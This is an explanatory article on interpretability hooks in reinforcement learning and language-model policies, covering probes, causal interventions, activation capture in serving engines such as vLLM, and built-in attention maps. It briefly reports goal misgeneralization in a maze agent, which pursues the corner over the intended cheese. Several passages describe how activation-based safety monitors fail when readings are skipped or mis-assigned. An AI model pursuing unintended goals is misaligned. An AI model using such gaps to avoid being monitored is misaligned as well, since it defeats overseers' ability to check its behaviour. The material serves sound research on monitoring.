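# Interpretability hooks built into the policies of reinforcement learning agents

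## What a policy hook is and how to judge one

An interpretability hook is a place in the policy of a reinforcement learning agent where people can read or change an internal value while the policy runs. The policy is the function that turns what the agent observes into its next action. In current systems it is usually a neural network, which computes the action through many intermediate numbers that have no labels. Researchers build hooks into policies, or attach them afterwards, to find out how the network arrives at an action, to monitor it in use, and sometimes to correct it. Any hook will yield numbers, but they may have little to do with how the agent reached its decision, and much of the research on hooks tries to determine whether they do.

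### The agent and its policy

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. At each time step the agent receives an observation of its environment and picks an action. The environment then returns a new observation and a number called the reward. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard formal version, the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a function giving the probability of each next state, a reward function, and a discount factor γ, at most 1, that sets how much later rewards count. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. A value function estimates that sum in advance. For instance, the action-value function Q(s, a) gives the expected sum if the agent takes action a in state s and then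 follows its policy.

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies an agent that walks through randomly generated mazes towards a piece of cheese. The observation is a picture of the maze, the actions are moves, and the agent gets a reward when it reaches the cheese. The policy network has 3.5 million weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. They are arranged in 15 convolutional layers, each of which is one stage of the computation. The numbers a layer produces are its activations, which change with every picture, while the weights stay fixed after training. About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid, for a total of 32,768 numbers.

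### Reading, writing and the path to the action

Mini and colleagues placed the cheese in different spots and looked at the grids. In 11 of the 128 channels, the high activations moved with the cheese. Looking at the grids in this way is reading from a hook. The readout is what people see, in this case a rough map with a bright patch where the cheese lies.

The same place in the network can also be used for an intervention, a deliberate change made to test whether behaviour changes as the readout implies. The researchers set a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5 and let the rest of the network run as usual. The agent often ignored the real cheese and walked to the part of the maze that corresponded to the edited grid cell. This control was only partial, and it was weaker for targets far from the route to the top-right corner, where the cheese had always been during training.

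Most concepts can't be seen by eye as the cheese can, so researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a concept from the network's activations. The common kind, a linear probe, learns a list of weights for each possible answer. It multiplies each activation by its matching weight, adds up the products for each answer, and picks the answer with the highest total.

Readouts also differ in how they relate to the action. Channel 55 gives an in-path readout, because the network computes the action from its values. A probe gives a side readout, because deleting the probe would not change how the agent plays, even though the activations fed to the probe lie on the path to the action. A second, simpler model that imitates the policy is also a side readout. Designers can put readable values into the path on purpose. A concept bottleneck, for example, is a layer of named variables through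 which information must pass before the action. The chain of thought that a language model writes before acting is also in the path, because it becomes input to the model's later computation. However, a value on the path may still have no influence on the action.

### The baseline test

One test of any readout is whether people can recover the value better from the hook than from the observation alone. A network that maps its input to an output by fixed arithmetic cannot contain information that was not in the complete input. *Before the Choice* (2026), a framework for studying representations of future behaviour in language models, starts from this fact. A good probe can show that the network has put existing information into a form that is easy to pick up, but only if the experimenter compares it with a probe that works from the input.

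In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) ran this comparison on an agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Their probes predicted, square by square, how the agent would later move and push boxes. Probes trained on the network's hidden state did far better than baseline probes trained on the raw board. The smallest hidden-state probes had only 160 parameters and took the activations for a single square as input, so they had little capacity to compute the answer themselves.

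A related check guards against a probe that simply memorises labels. The experimenter trains the same kind of probe on a control task with randomly assigned labels, then subtracts that probe's accuracy from the accuracy of the probe trained on the real concept. The difference is called selectivity.

If the policy has memory, its activations can carry traces of earlier observations, so a fair baseline must also receive those observations. A hook that fails the test can still be useful. For example, the maze picture shows the cheese openly, so a probe on the pixels might well find it as easily as a probe on channel 55. The test matters most when a readout is supposed to reveal something the network computed, such as a plan, and much less when it is supposed to show which visible fact the network acts on.

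### The intervention test

A value may be perfectly readable and play no part in the decision. Take a toy policy for the maze that decides at each fork whether to turn right or left. It has two hidden values. The value h1 is +1 if the top-right corner lies to the right and −1 if it lies to the left; h2 does the same for the cheese. The policy computes

score = 2 × h1 + 0 × h2

and turns right when the score is positive. A probe for "the cheese is to the right" can simply copy h2, and it will never be wrong. Someone who saw only the probe's perfect record might conclude that the agent steers by the cheese. Interventions tell a different story.

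| | h1 | h2 | Score | Turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | +1 | +1 | 2 | right |
| Flip h2 | +1 | −1 | 2 | right |
| Flip h1 | −1 | +1 | −2 | left |

The policy encodes the direction of the cheese but acts on the direction of the corner. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives a similar example, a small network that adds three numbers. One hidden value equals the sum of the first two inputs and another equals the third input, so a probe can read both without error. But the output weights on both are zero, and the network computes its answer entirely from a separate hidden value that holds the full sum.

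Trained networks do store information that their task does not require. In controlled synthetic tests, *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that probes could extract such information with high accuracy. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that a probe may detect something merely correlated with its target. In the toy policy, for example, if the cheese always sits in the corner during training, h1 and h2 always agree, so a probe that copies h1 scores just as well as one that copies h2.

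Two studies of language models measured the gap between what a network encodes and what it uses. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* tested a BERT model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Probes found the relation between two noun phrases at nearly every location tested, but swapping in activations from a different sentence pair changed the answer as predicted at only a few. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a truth probe on Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model was under instructions to answer falsely. They split the activations into thousands of component features and ranked these by their weight in the probe and, separately, by how strongly the model's answer responded to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, so most of those the probe weighted heavily were not among those that most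 affected the answer. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped the answer on 13 to 27% of statements, compared with 6% for an equal number that ranked high only for the probe and 1% for random ones. The probe-only features therefore had some effect, and these results cover only one probe on one model.

The cheese channels do fairly well here. Mini and colleagues replaced the activations of all 11 channels with those from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in that maze, the most probable action at a fork changed in 40% of cases. When it was in the same place, the action still changed in 11%, so something in the channels besides the cheese's position also influences the action. The 40% would be hard to interpret without the 11%, because any disturbance can change behaviour. Other experimenters use different controls for the same purpose. *Response-Relevant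 Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes one for amnesic probing, a method that deletes a property from the activations and measures the effect on behaviour. The control deletes the same number of directions at random. Tiwari and colleagues also checked that the model still gave a valid True or False after each removal.

A null result can also mislead, because networks often hold several copies of the same information and editing one may do little while the others remain. Editing all 11 cheese channels steered the agent somewhat better than editing one, and moving the actual cheese steered it better still. Mini and colleagues infer that the network contains other cheese circuits they had not found. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) proposes choosing a task that cannot be solved without the property being studied. A model that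 solves the task must then use the property somewhere, and the experimenter only has to find where. The training mazes don't meet that condition, since an agent can do well by running to the corner and ignoring the cheese.

### The stability test

A readout that passes both checks may fail them after further training, because the weights change. In the toy policy, a little more training on mazes with the cheese in other places could raise the second coefficient from 0 to 3, and flipping h2 would then reverse the turn. Training could also leave the coefficients unchanged but alter what h1 represents. A probe fitted to the earlier activations would then still produce confident but outdated predictions.

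A hook's value can also stop driving the agent's actions under new conditions, without any retraining. Mini and colleagues moved the cheese out of the top-right corner and tested the agent in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the corner diverged. It reached the cheese in about 71% of them. In others it went to the corner, an example of goal misgeneralization, the competent pursuit of a goal that the designers did not intend. Three distances, including that from the fork to the cheese, predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese. The link between readout and action also depended on where the cheese was. When the researchers swapped in activations that placed the cheese far from the top-right corner, these did not steer the agent, much as real cheese there did not. Channel 55 can therefore mark the cheese correctly while the agent walks to the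 corner. People who rely on a hook need to know under what conditions its value still drives the action, which they could not have learned from an experiment confined to the training mazes.

### Interpretable by construction, or examined after training

All this testing is necessary because the network is opaque. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) argue in *Interpretable Machine Learning* that for high-stakes decisions people should instead use models whose reasoning they can follow from the outset. In their formulation, training minimises the average error plus C times a penalty for being hard to interpret, where C sets how much accuracy to trade for clarity. Such a policy might be a short decision tree that balances a pole on a cart by checking the pole's angle and speed.

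Rudin and colleagues object to explaining opaque models partly because an explanation that matched the model everywhere would make the model redundant. If the model is still needed, its explanation must be wrong somewhere, and when something looks wrong, people cannot easily tell whether the error is in the model or the explanation. Rudin and colleagues also deny that making a model interpretable generally reduces its accuracy, because many problems have a large set of almost equally good models, which probably includes a simple one.

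The evidence for that last claim comes from prediction on tables and images, and it applies only partly to agents. Rudin and colleagues acknowledge that, as of 2021, they knew of no general, well-performing method for interpretable deep reinforcement learning. The rule-based policies they single out as interesting scored slightly lower than the neural networks those policies imitated, and could not take raw images as input.

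Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) made the case for interpretable agents in *Towards a Research Community in Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, when they founded the InterpPol workshop on interpretable policies. They argue that a heatmap shows which part of an image mattered but not why, and that it can mislead badly when the decision-maker is a reinforcement learning agent. Rules over recognisable objects would let people spot a bad shortcut and remove it. They also acknowledge that trees that imitate neural policies grow too deep to read, that methods that train readable policies directly tend to be unstable, and that the field has no agreed definition or measure of interpretability. Ringer and Tokio (2026) address the size of trees in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*. They cut pieces from a tree, run it again, and keep the cut only if the result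 is no worse according to a statistical test.

By contrast, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025), in *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, recommend examining trained networks as they are. They argue that constrained designs scale poorly to complex tasks and to many interacting agents, often lose performance, and fail to capture behaviour that emerges only in training. Rebuilding an existing network may also be impractical. This is a position paper, and many of the applications it lists are speculative. The authors also concede that after-the-fact methods have produced illusions, that the measures these methods use often predict little, and that nobody has a true explanation to check the results against. Their argument therefore supports applying such methods to large systems without establishing that the results are correct.

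Distillation is a middle course in which researchers first train a neural policy and then fit a simpler model to its behaviour. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli, 2025) extracts linear policies this way, and *ReShap* (2026) fits decision trees and linear models to every state and action from the trained policy's test runs. Milani and colleagues warn that the simpler model remains an approximation and may go wrong in situations that did not occur in those runs. How much this matters depends on which model is then used to choose actions. If the simpler model replaces the network, it becomes the policy and people can read decisions from it directly, but if the network still chooses the actions, the simpler model is a side readout and has to pass the same tests as any other.

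Building a hook into a neural policy is a compromise between interpretability and performance. The designer constrains one layer or adds one output, and leaves the rest of the network free to learn. The policy can still achieve most of the performance of an unconstrained network, but most of it remains opaque, including how the free part uses the readable values.

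## Reading activations in code: how it is done and what it costs

Every test of a hook starts with a recorded activation. For a small policy such as the maze network, a researcher can record one with a few lines of code and little overhead. Recording is harder when the policy is a language model that acts by writing text and calling tools, because the model may run across several processors and handle many conversations at once. Recording can then slow the agent down, mix up activations from different conversations, or slightly change what the agent does.

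### Forward hooks and hook points

Researchers write most of these networks in PyTorch, a Python library that builds a network out of modules. A module is a part of the network with its own code, such as a layer, and can contain smaller modules. A forward pass is one run of the network on an input. Language models process text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and a forward pass produces a score for every possible next token. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each token has a list of numbers called the residual stream, and each layer adds its results to those numbers.

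PyTorch allows a researcher to attach a function to any module. This is a forward hook, and it runs each time the module finishes:

```python
saved = []

def record(module, inputs, output):
    saved.append(output.detach().cpu())

handle = policy.layers[20].register_forward_hook(record)
```

Each forward pass adds a new copy of layer 20's output to the list. `detach` separates the copy from the calculations used in training, and `cpu` moves it from the graphics processor (GPU), which runs the network, to the computer's main memory. If the function returns a value, PyTorch uses that value in place of the module's output, so the same mechanism also works for interventions.

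Forward hooks give access only to a module's inputs and outputs. If the module's code computes a, then computes b from a and returns b, the hook receives b but not a. In *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) address this with hook points, tiny modules that copy their input and return it unchanged. The programmer places a hook point between the line that computes a and the line that computes b, which takes two lines of code in their tool, DMI-Lib. TransformerLens, a popular research library, instead supplies its own version of the whole transformer with hooks built in. Yu and colleagues consider that unsuitable for production because operators would have to run the rewritten model.

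### Why serving engines make capture hard

Agents generate a lot of text, so developers usually run large models in a serving engine, a program built for speed, such as vLLM or SGLang. The interpretability company Goodfire needed activations for 3 billion tokens from Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion parameters. At 100 tokens a second, this would have taken about a year. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how the company modified SGLang to capture activations at 14,000 tokens a second on a machine with eight GPUs, so that ten such machines could finish in six hours. Serving engines reach these speeds by rearranging the computation, and a simple forward hook stops working as a result.

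Batching complicates reading activations, because an engine combines tokens from many users' requests into a single forward pass. Suppose request A has just arrived with a five-token prompt, while B and C are each waiting for their next token. The engine stacks all seven tokens into one table, with A in rows 1 to 5, B in row 6 and C in row 7. On the next pass A needs only one row, and if B has finished, a new request D may take its place. A hook on layer 20 receives the table without labels showing which request each row belongs to. The plug-in vLLM-Lens therefore uses the engine's list of where each request starts and ends to split the table by request.

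Mistakes in handling stored state can make a safety system fail. *Language Model Security Modules* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that refuses a request when activations indicate harmful content. The system ties its stored state to individual requests and clears that state when a new request arrives. Without these two steps, it released 878 responses to harmful test prompts that it otherwise refused.

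Long prompts add to the book-keeping because engines split them into chunks and process each chunk in a separate pass. Engines also store intermediate results for tokens they have already processed. An agent typically resends its whole history at every step, and if the engine reuses the stored results instead of running those tokens again, a hook records nothing for them. According to Schmitt-Ulms, in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, earlier capture code for vLLM had to switch this reuse off. Since version 0.18.0, vLLM has had its own capture feature, which keeps activations in the same paged memory system as the reusable results. It saves activations only for prompt tokens, so capturing them for text the agent generated requires submitting the finished text again as a prompt.

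A large model may also be split across GPUs, each of which computes part of a layer. Goodfire captured the residual stream just after the GPUs had combined their partial results, so it did not have to reassemble the stream. In vLLM-Lens, only one GPU in the group records the residual stream, because all of them hold the same copy at that point, but an intervention has to be made on every GPU. vLLM stores the residual stream as two tables of numbers, so the hook in *VERS* (2026), a method for steering reasoning models, has to add them together to get the right quantity.

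The greatest obstacle for forward hooks is the CUDA graph. A forward pass consists of many short GPU operations, and launching them one at a time from the CPU takes up a good part of the total time. *Foundry* (2026), a system for starting engines faster, describes the usual remedy, in which the engine records all the operations of one pass as a CUDA graph and later launches them together. A forward hook is Python code, so it doesn't run when the engine replays the graph. To use such a hook, the operator has to switch to eager mode, in which the engine launches every operation separately.

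How much this slows the model depends on the hardware. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) measured a 7-billion-parameter model serving a single request. CUDA graphs made it 1.26 times as fast on an H100, a high-end data-centre GPU, but only 1.03 times as fast on the slower L4, where memory speed was the limit.

Optimisations can also silently stop a capture from running. Zhang and colleagues therefore check on each request that the planned readings took place, and treat a missing reading as a failure. Without such a check, an operator could mistake an empty record for a sign that nothing was wrong.

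### Following one activation to storage

DMI-Lib is designed to keep the recorded graph intact. The output of layer 20 for the third token of request A, for example, reaches storage in five steps.

1. The forward pass arrives at the hook point, which launches a GPU operation that copies the layer's table into a reserved area of GPU memory. The model carries on with the original. Because the copy is a GPU operation too, it becomes part of the recorded graph.
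2. The GPU writes a short note saying where the copy is, how long it is and that it is ready.
3. A program on the main processor keeps checking for these notes. Once enough copies are ready, it moves them together to a part of main memory that the GPU can write to directly.
4. A second program moves the data to ordinary memory and matches it with a list, prepared before the pass, of which request and token each row belongs to. It then cuts out the rows for request A.
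5. The rows go into a database, where a researcher can look up layer 20, request A, token 3.

The model waits for these steps only if the reserved area fills up. To measure the effect of the GPU-side copying, Yu and colleagues replaced it with Python callbacks. On a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the overhead rose from 1.4% to 21.6% for processing a prompt, and from 5.1% to 63.7% for generating a token.

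If the model produces activations faster than the connection to main memory can carry them, the user of DMI-Lib must choose whether the model pauses until there is room or the tool skips some requests. Skipping may be acceptable for research statistics, but it would leave a safety monitor with no readings for the skipped requests.

IBM's plug-in vLLM Hook reads a configuration file that lists the layers or attention heads to capture. Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *vLLM Hook v1*, distinguish passive programming, which records values without affecting generation, from active programming, which changes those values. Version 1 places its capture operations inside the CUDA graphs by default and keeps forward hooks as an option for eager mode. The project's repository, IBM's *vLLM Hook*, lets users record every token or only the last. If they record only the last, the delay does not grow with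 the length of the prompt.

vLLM-Lens is narrower, since it works only with the residual stream, but it runs on very large models spread over several machines. Its users can also record one request and intervene on another within the same batch.

Another approach is to capture activations after the agent has finished. *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026) did this with agents that search for information, feeding each complete transcript back through vLLM and recording the values from which attention is computed. A single pass is enough because, in these models, the activations at each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. Goodfire used the same approach and could do without CUDA graphs, which mainly help when a model generates tokens one by one. Replaying transcripts takes little compute and suits research, but it happens too late for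 a monitor meant to stop an action.

### What the benchmarks measured

The figures in the table come from the developers of DMI-Lib and vLLM-Lens, who tested their own tools against the alternatives.

| Tool | Baseline without capture | Set-up | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMI-Lib, offline batches | Hugging Face Transformers | Three models of 4 to 14 billion parameters on one H100, 7 hooks per layer | 0.4 to 6.8% |
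| PyTorch forward hooks | Hugging Face Transformers | Same | 34.0 to 59.8% |
| NNsight, a research library | Hugging Face Transformers | Same | 54.1 to 71.2% |
| DMI-Lib, online serving | vLLM | Same models, output of every layer, moderate load | about 6% on average |
| vLLM-Lens | vLLM | OPT-30B, one layer, 1,000 completions | about 20% |

The percentages are not directly comparable because the baselines differ. Hugging Face Transformers, a standard library for running models, is much slower than vLLM. In the vLLM-Lens test, the plug-in ran about 20% slower than plain vLLM but 8.1 times faster than Transformers. The vLLM-Lens developers acknowledge that they tuned the plug-in on the same computer cluster they used for the test. It was 10.6 times faster than the version of NNsight available at the time, but a newer version of NNsight matched it on one GPU in a provisional test.

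DMI-Lib's low overhead depends on how much data it handles. Yu and colleagues also tested it on prompts alone, which produce activations fastest. A small set of hooks added 13 to 32% overhead. With all 325 hooks, including full attention patterns, the overhead was 575 to 726%, compared with 807% for ordinary PyTorch hooks. When DMI-Lib skipped some requests, its overhead fell from 692 to 56%. The main benchmarks kept the database in memory. In a separate test, writing it to disk added 4.9% to the running time, compared with 1.3% in memory.

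In the online test at one request per second, the median wait for the first token was 152 to 252 milliseconds with vLLM Hook, compared with 12 to 34 with plain vLLM. However, Yu and colleagues cite version 0, which paused the model to copy data and prevented the use of CUDA graphs. Ko and colleagues state that version 1 has only a small overhead during generation, but they give no figure.

Results from two other systems also suggest that activations can be captured inside the graph with little overhead. Zhang and colleagues' system kept at least 96% of vLLM's normal throughput. In *OrigaMI*, Blum, Silberstein and David (2026) ran nine interpretability programs one at a time on vLLM and lost 1.8% of throughput on average. Changing a single layer's activations increased the time per token by 1.2% in their system, 154% in NNsight and 443% in TransformerLens. These results also come from the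 developers' own tests, but several groups have now reported low overhead for similar designs.

### When reading changes the output

A hook that only reads activations can still change the model's output. To save time, a compiler fuses several operations into one, and the intermediate values may stay in a 32-bit format and never reach the GPU's main memory. A hook point between the operations forces the value into memory in the model's storage format, often 16-bit bf16. Between 1 and 2, bf16 values are about 0.008 apart, so 1.003 is rounded to 1, and the rest of the network computes with the rounded number.

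Yu and colleagues tested whether each type of hook changed the output of a 0.6-billion-parameter model in vLLM. Most hooks left the output identical to the last bit, including those on the attention output, the feed-forward part of each layer (MLP) and the final scores. Hooks on the queries and keys, two sets of numbers from which the model computes attention, changed the output slightly in 16-bit arithmetic (bf16) but not in 32-bit. Blum and colleagues found that their system produced the same tokens as plain vLLM as long as their programs only read activations.

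If an agent's two best actions have nearly equal scores, a tiny rounding difference may change which one scores higher, and the rest of the run then follows from a different action. Such differences can come from batching as well as from hooks. Zhang and colleagues point out that a request's activations can depend slightly on which other requests share its batch, because the GPU does the arithmetic differently. vLLM has a mode that removes this effect but runs more slowly. To test whether a hook disturbs the agent, an experimenter should compare runs with and without it, while either holding the batch fixed or using that mode.

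### Why attention scores are missing

Attention scores determine how much each token draws on the tokens before it, and many proposed readouts are based on them. Hooks in a modern engine usually cannot capture them, because the engine never stores them. For each token, the model compares its query with the key of every earlier token, which gives a raw score s for each. It turns these into weights that sum to 1:

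weight of token c = exp(s_c) / (exp(s_1) + exp(s_2) + … + exp(s_n))

The output is a weighted sum of the values, a third set of numbers. A straightforward program writes the whole table of weights to memory. For 10,000 tokens, the table has 100 million entries, or 200 MB at 2 bytes each, and every attention head in every layer has its own table.

FlashAttention, now the default method in vLLM and SGLang, processes the earlier tokens in blocks and keeps only running totals of the softmax denominator and the weighted values. The final denominator is known only after the last block, when the individual scores have already been discarded. DMI-Lib's hook points can't reach these scores either, because they are computed inside a single fused GPU operation.

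One way to read attention weights is to go back to the slower form of attention, as Yu and colleagues did for a demonstration on a 17-token prompt. Another is to save the queries and keys and recompute the weights later, as vLLM Hook does. Blum and colleagues modified FlashAttention itself to keep every weight above a chosen threshold. The softmax denominator only grows from block to block, so a token's share can only fall. The program can drop any token whose share is already below the threshold and check the remaining ones at the end. With a threshold of 0.05, at most 20 tokens can remain for each query, because the weights sum to 1. On an 8-billion-parameter model with prompts of about 16,000 tokens, this method reduced throughput by 5.2%, compared with 19.9% for recomputing the scores. It loses the weights below the threshold, so it suits readouts that look for strong attention to a few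 places.

### How much there is to store

*Before the Choice* gives the dimensions for Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google. The experiment recorded 62 vectors of 5,376 numbers at a single token, with 2 bytes per number:

62 × 5,376 × 2 bytes = 666,624 bytes, or about 0.67 MB per token

An agent run of 10,000 tokens would therefore fill about 6.7 GB, and 500 such runs would fill 3.3 TB. The experiment used just 3.43 GB for its 4,800 prompts because it recorded only the last token of each.

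Activations from other models take up similar amounts of space. In *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026) calculate that the activations for 1,500 tokens take up 1.97 GB in a model with 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per vector. Recording the attention output, the feed-forward output and the layer output triples this to about 5.9 GB. Goodfire's activations for 3 billion tokens, from only one layer, took up about 33 TB after compression.

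The simplest way to reduce storage is to record fewer layers. One layer of Gemma-4-31B takes about 11 kB per token, or 108 MB for the 10,000-token run. A system can also run a probe on the GPU and keep only its score, which Blum and colleagues put at a few bytes per request. But researchers can't use that score to answer questions they think of later. To test a new probe on old runs, they need either the stored activations or the transcripts and exact weights to replay the runs.

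### Which copy of the policy the hook reads

Reinforcement learning of a language model alternates between generating runs and updating the weights. Developers often keep one copy of the model in a serving engine, which is good at generation, and another in a training framework, which is good at updates. They send the new weights to the engine after an update. A hook can be on either copy, and the two copies may produce different activations for the same input.

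The engine and the trainer may have different weights. Suppose the engine generates a run with the weights from update 100, and the trainer has reached update 102 when it processes that run. Activations captured in the trainer then come from a policy that did not choose the actions in the run. Even with the same weights, the activations can differ because the two programs do the arithmetic differently. Schmitt-Ulms warns that small mismatches between the hidden states of Transformers and vLLM can cause bugs when developers train a second model on those states.

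To study how the agent chose an action, researchers should read activations from the generating copy, because those activations produced the action. If training has to backpropagate through the captured activations, they should hook the updated copy, since a serving engine does not keep the intermediate values that backpropagation needs. A probe score used only as a reward could come from either copy. vLLM Hook, vLLM-Lens and DMI-Lib all work on the generating side, and the DMI-Lib repository, *DMI*, lists support for large-scale training frameworks only as a future goal. On the training side, researchers can use PyTorch's forward hooks. With either copy, they should store the weight-update number with each activation, since further training can make a probe outdated.

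## Attention maps built into the policy

An attention map is a grid of weights, one for each region of the picture, which people can lay over the screen as bright and dark patches. The designer of a game-playing agent can make these weights the only route from the picture to the action. *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (Mott, Zoran and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent with a built-in attention map that plays Atari console games, a standard benchmark. The map is an in-path readout because the agent computes its action from a sum that uses these weights.

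### Queries, keys and values

The agent consists of an image network and a recurrent core, which carries a state from one time step to the next.

1. The image network turns the frame, 210 by 160 pixels, into a grid of 27 by 20 locations. For each location it produces a key of 8 numbers, used for matching, and a value of 120 numbers, which holds the content.
2. The agent appends the same 64 fixed numbers, which encode the location's position, to its key and its value.
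3. The core produces four queries from its state after the previous step. It therefore sets the queries before it receives anything from the new frame.
4. For each query, the agent multiplies the query by each location's key, number by number, and adds up the products. A softmax then turns these scores into weights, as in a language model but over locations instead of tokens. The weights are the map.
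5. The weighted sum of the values is the answer to the query.
6. The core receives the four answers, together with the queries, the last action and the last reward, and computes the next action.

For a query q, with key k and value v at each of the 540 locations:

weights = softmax(q · k_1, …, q · k_540)

answer = Σ_i weight_i × v_i

In a small example, the grid has only four locations. Each key has two numbers, one for "ghost" and one for "pellet". Each value also has two, one for danger and one for the column (−1 for left, +1 for right). The query is (4, 0), which searches for ghosts.

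| Location | Content | Key | Score | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | empty | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.017 | (0, −1) |
| Top right | ghost | (1, 0) | 4 | 0.948 | (1, +1) |
| Bottom left | pellet | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.017 | (0, −1) |
| Bottom right | empty | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.017 | (0, +1) |

The core receives an answer of about (0.95, 0.93), which indicates that there is danger and that it is on the right. The map shows one bright cell at the top right. In the real agent, the four answers contain 736 numbers in total, compared with 99,360 in the full grid of values, so the agent has to select which information to use.

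The position numbers preserve information about where things are, which the sum would otherwise discard. They also let a query match on position, to return whatever is at a given place, as well as on content, to find an object wherever it is. Mott and colleagues coloured the maps to show whether content or position contributed more to the attention score. In the racing game Enduro, one head (a query with its map) mostly followed the player's car and the displayed score by matching on content, and another mostly attended to a fixed area ahead of the car.

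### Scores and strategies on Atari

Mott and colleagues trained a separate agent on each of 57 games and scored it on a scale where random play is 0% and a human player is 100%. The attention agents' median score was 407.1%, compared with 284.5% for a deeper network without attention or memory and 45.0% for the same network with memory added. The results varied widely between games. In Seaquest, the attention agent scored 546.5% and the network without attention or memory scored 8.5%, but in Chopper Command they scored 12.3% and 5,885.2% respectively. On seven games, the attention agents' median fell from 541.1% to 274.7% when the queries were fixed after training instead of depending on the core's state.

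The bright patches usually covered the player, enemies and the displayed score. In Ms. Pac-Man, they ran along the corridors ahead of the player, which Mott and colleagues interpret as scanning possible routes for ghosts. In Space Invaders, patches that the researchers call trip-wires stayed on either side of the player's ship, and the ship moved away when a bullet crossed one. Both interpretations come from watching the maps alongside the play.

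They also tested the map experimentally. They pasted an extra fish into the Seaquest picture, at a place and time where none appeared in training. The map highlighted the fish, and the agent moved towards it and fired. The fish existed only in the picture, so the shot did nothing, and the agent turned back and fired again. In a second test, they set every weight below a tenth of the map's maximum to zero and rescaled the rest. Scores in four games stayed broadly similar, so the agent was not relying on small amounts of information from the low-weight areas.

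### Lining up the map with the picture

An attention map is much coarser than the image the agent sees, so people usually stretch it to fit over the image. Pham and Cangelosi (2025), in *Pay Attention to What and Where?*, point out that this can put highlights in the wrong place. A convolutional network computes each cell of the map from a window of pixels, and neighbouring windows normally overlap. Suppose the image is 84 pixels wide and the map has 7 columns, each computed from a window 36 pixels wide, with windows starting 8 pixels apart. The leftmost window covers pixels 0 to 36, so its centre is at 18. After stretching, each column is 84 / 7 = 12 pixels wide, so the centre of the leftmost column is at 6. Highlights in that column therefore appear 12 pixels too far left, while those in the middle column are in the right place and those in the rightmost are 12 pixels too far right. Because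 the windows overlap, a single object can also light up several cells.

The first stage of Pham and Cangelosi's Interpretable Feature Extractor uses non-overlapping windows, which removes the shift. It computes one score per cell, applies a softmax to get a single map, and multiplies each cell's features by the cell's weight. Unlike the 2019 agent, it keeps the weighted features in a grid instead of summing them across cells. A second stage of ordinary overlapping convolutions processes this grid, because non-overlapping windows alone make learning less efficient.

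On 57 Atari games, the design scored about as well as a version with overlapping windows in the first stage, slightly higher on one summary measure and slightly lower on the other. Removing the second stage lowered both. The maps followed objects closely. In the published videos of the 2019 agent playing Space Invaders, by contrast, one head's patches sat above and to the left of the enemies, and another's sat below and to the left. However, Pham and Cangelosi judged the maps by eye and did not intervene on them. The second stage could also amplify features that the map had dimmed, so the agent may still use a dark cell.

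An earlier remedy changed how the map was drawn and kept the network's windows the same. In *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019) highlighted the whole window of the image behind each cell instead of stretching the map. The highlights were in the right place but blurry. A version with smaller windows gave sharper maps but lower scores. The researchers traced part of the drop in score to summing over the grid, which discards positions. Adding that step to their standard agent cut its average Enduro score from 5,094 to 1,917.

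### Where the information came from and what the agent made of it

Even a perfectly aligned map doesn't show what the agent inferred from the bright areas, and the locations it shows are less exact than they look. In the four-cell example, the image network might also encode in the ghost's value that there is a pellet diagonally below. The core could then steer towards the pellet while the map showed only the ghost.

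Such mixing can easily happen in the 2019 agent. Each cell represents 8 by 8 pixels, but the layer sizes in the paper imply that its value depends on a window of about 36 by 36. The last layer of the image network also has a memory that lets information spread one cell further at every step, so within about 20 steps any cell could hold information about a distant part of the screen. The test that removed low weights can't rule this out, because it deletes the dark cells but not any information about them that the bright cells already hold.

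Later layers may also lose or transform information from the input. In *STAR*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied robot policies adapted from pretrained vision-language models rather than trained by reinforcement learning. They masked the target object in the camera image and measured how much each layer's activations changed. In one policy, the change increased up to the middle layers and then shrank in the late ones, close to the action. When they changed how the late layers combine their results, without editing any attention map, the robots' success rate rose by an average of 4.0 percentage points. An attention map from the early layers of such a policy could mark the object correctly even if little of that information reached the action.

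### Testing claims drawn from saliency maps

Many researchers made saliency maps for already trained agents that had no built-in attention. A saliency map scores each part of the input by how strongly it affects the output, but the policy does not use the map to choose its actions. One method blurs a small patch of the picture, runs the policy again and records how much the output changes. This is slow. According to *AEGIS* (2025), explaining one 80-by-80-pixel frame takes 256 runs of the network, while an attention map is produced with each action and needs no extra runs. Shi, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Supervised Discovering of Interpretable Features for Reinforcement Learning*, instead trained a second network to mask as much of the picture as possible while keeping the finished policy's action nearly the same.

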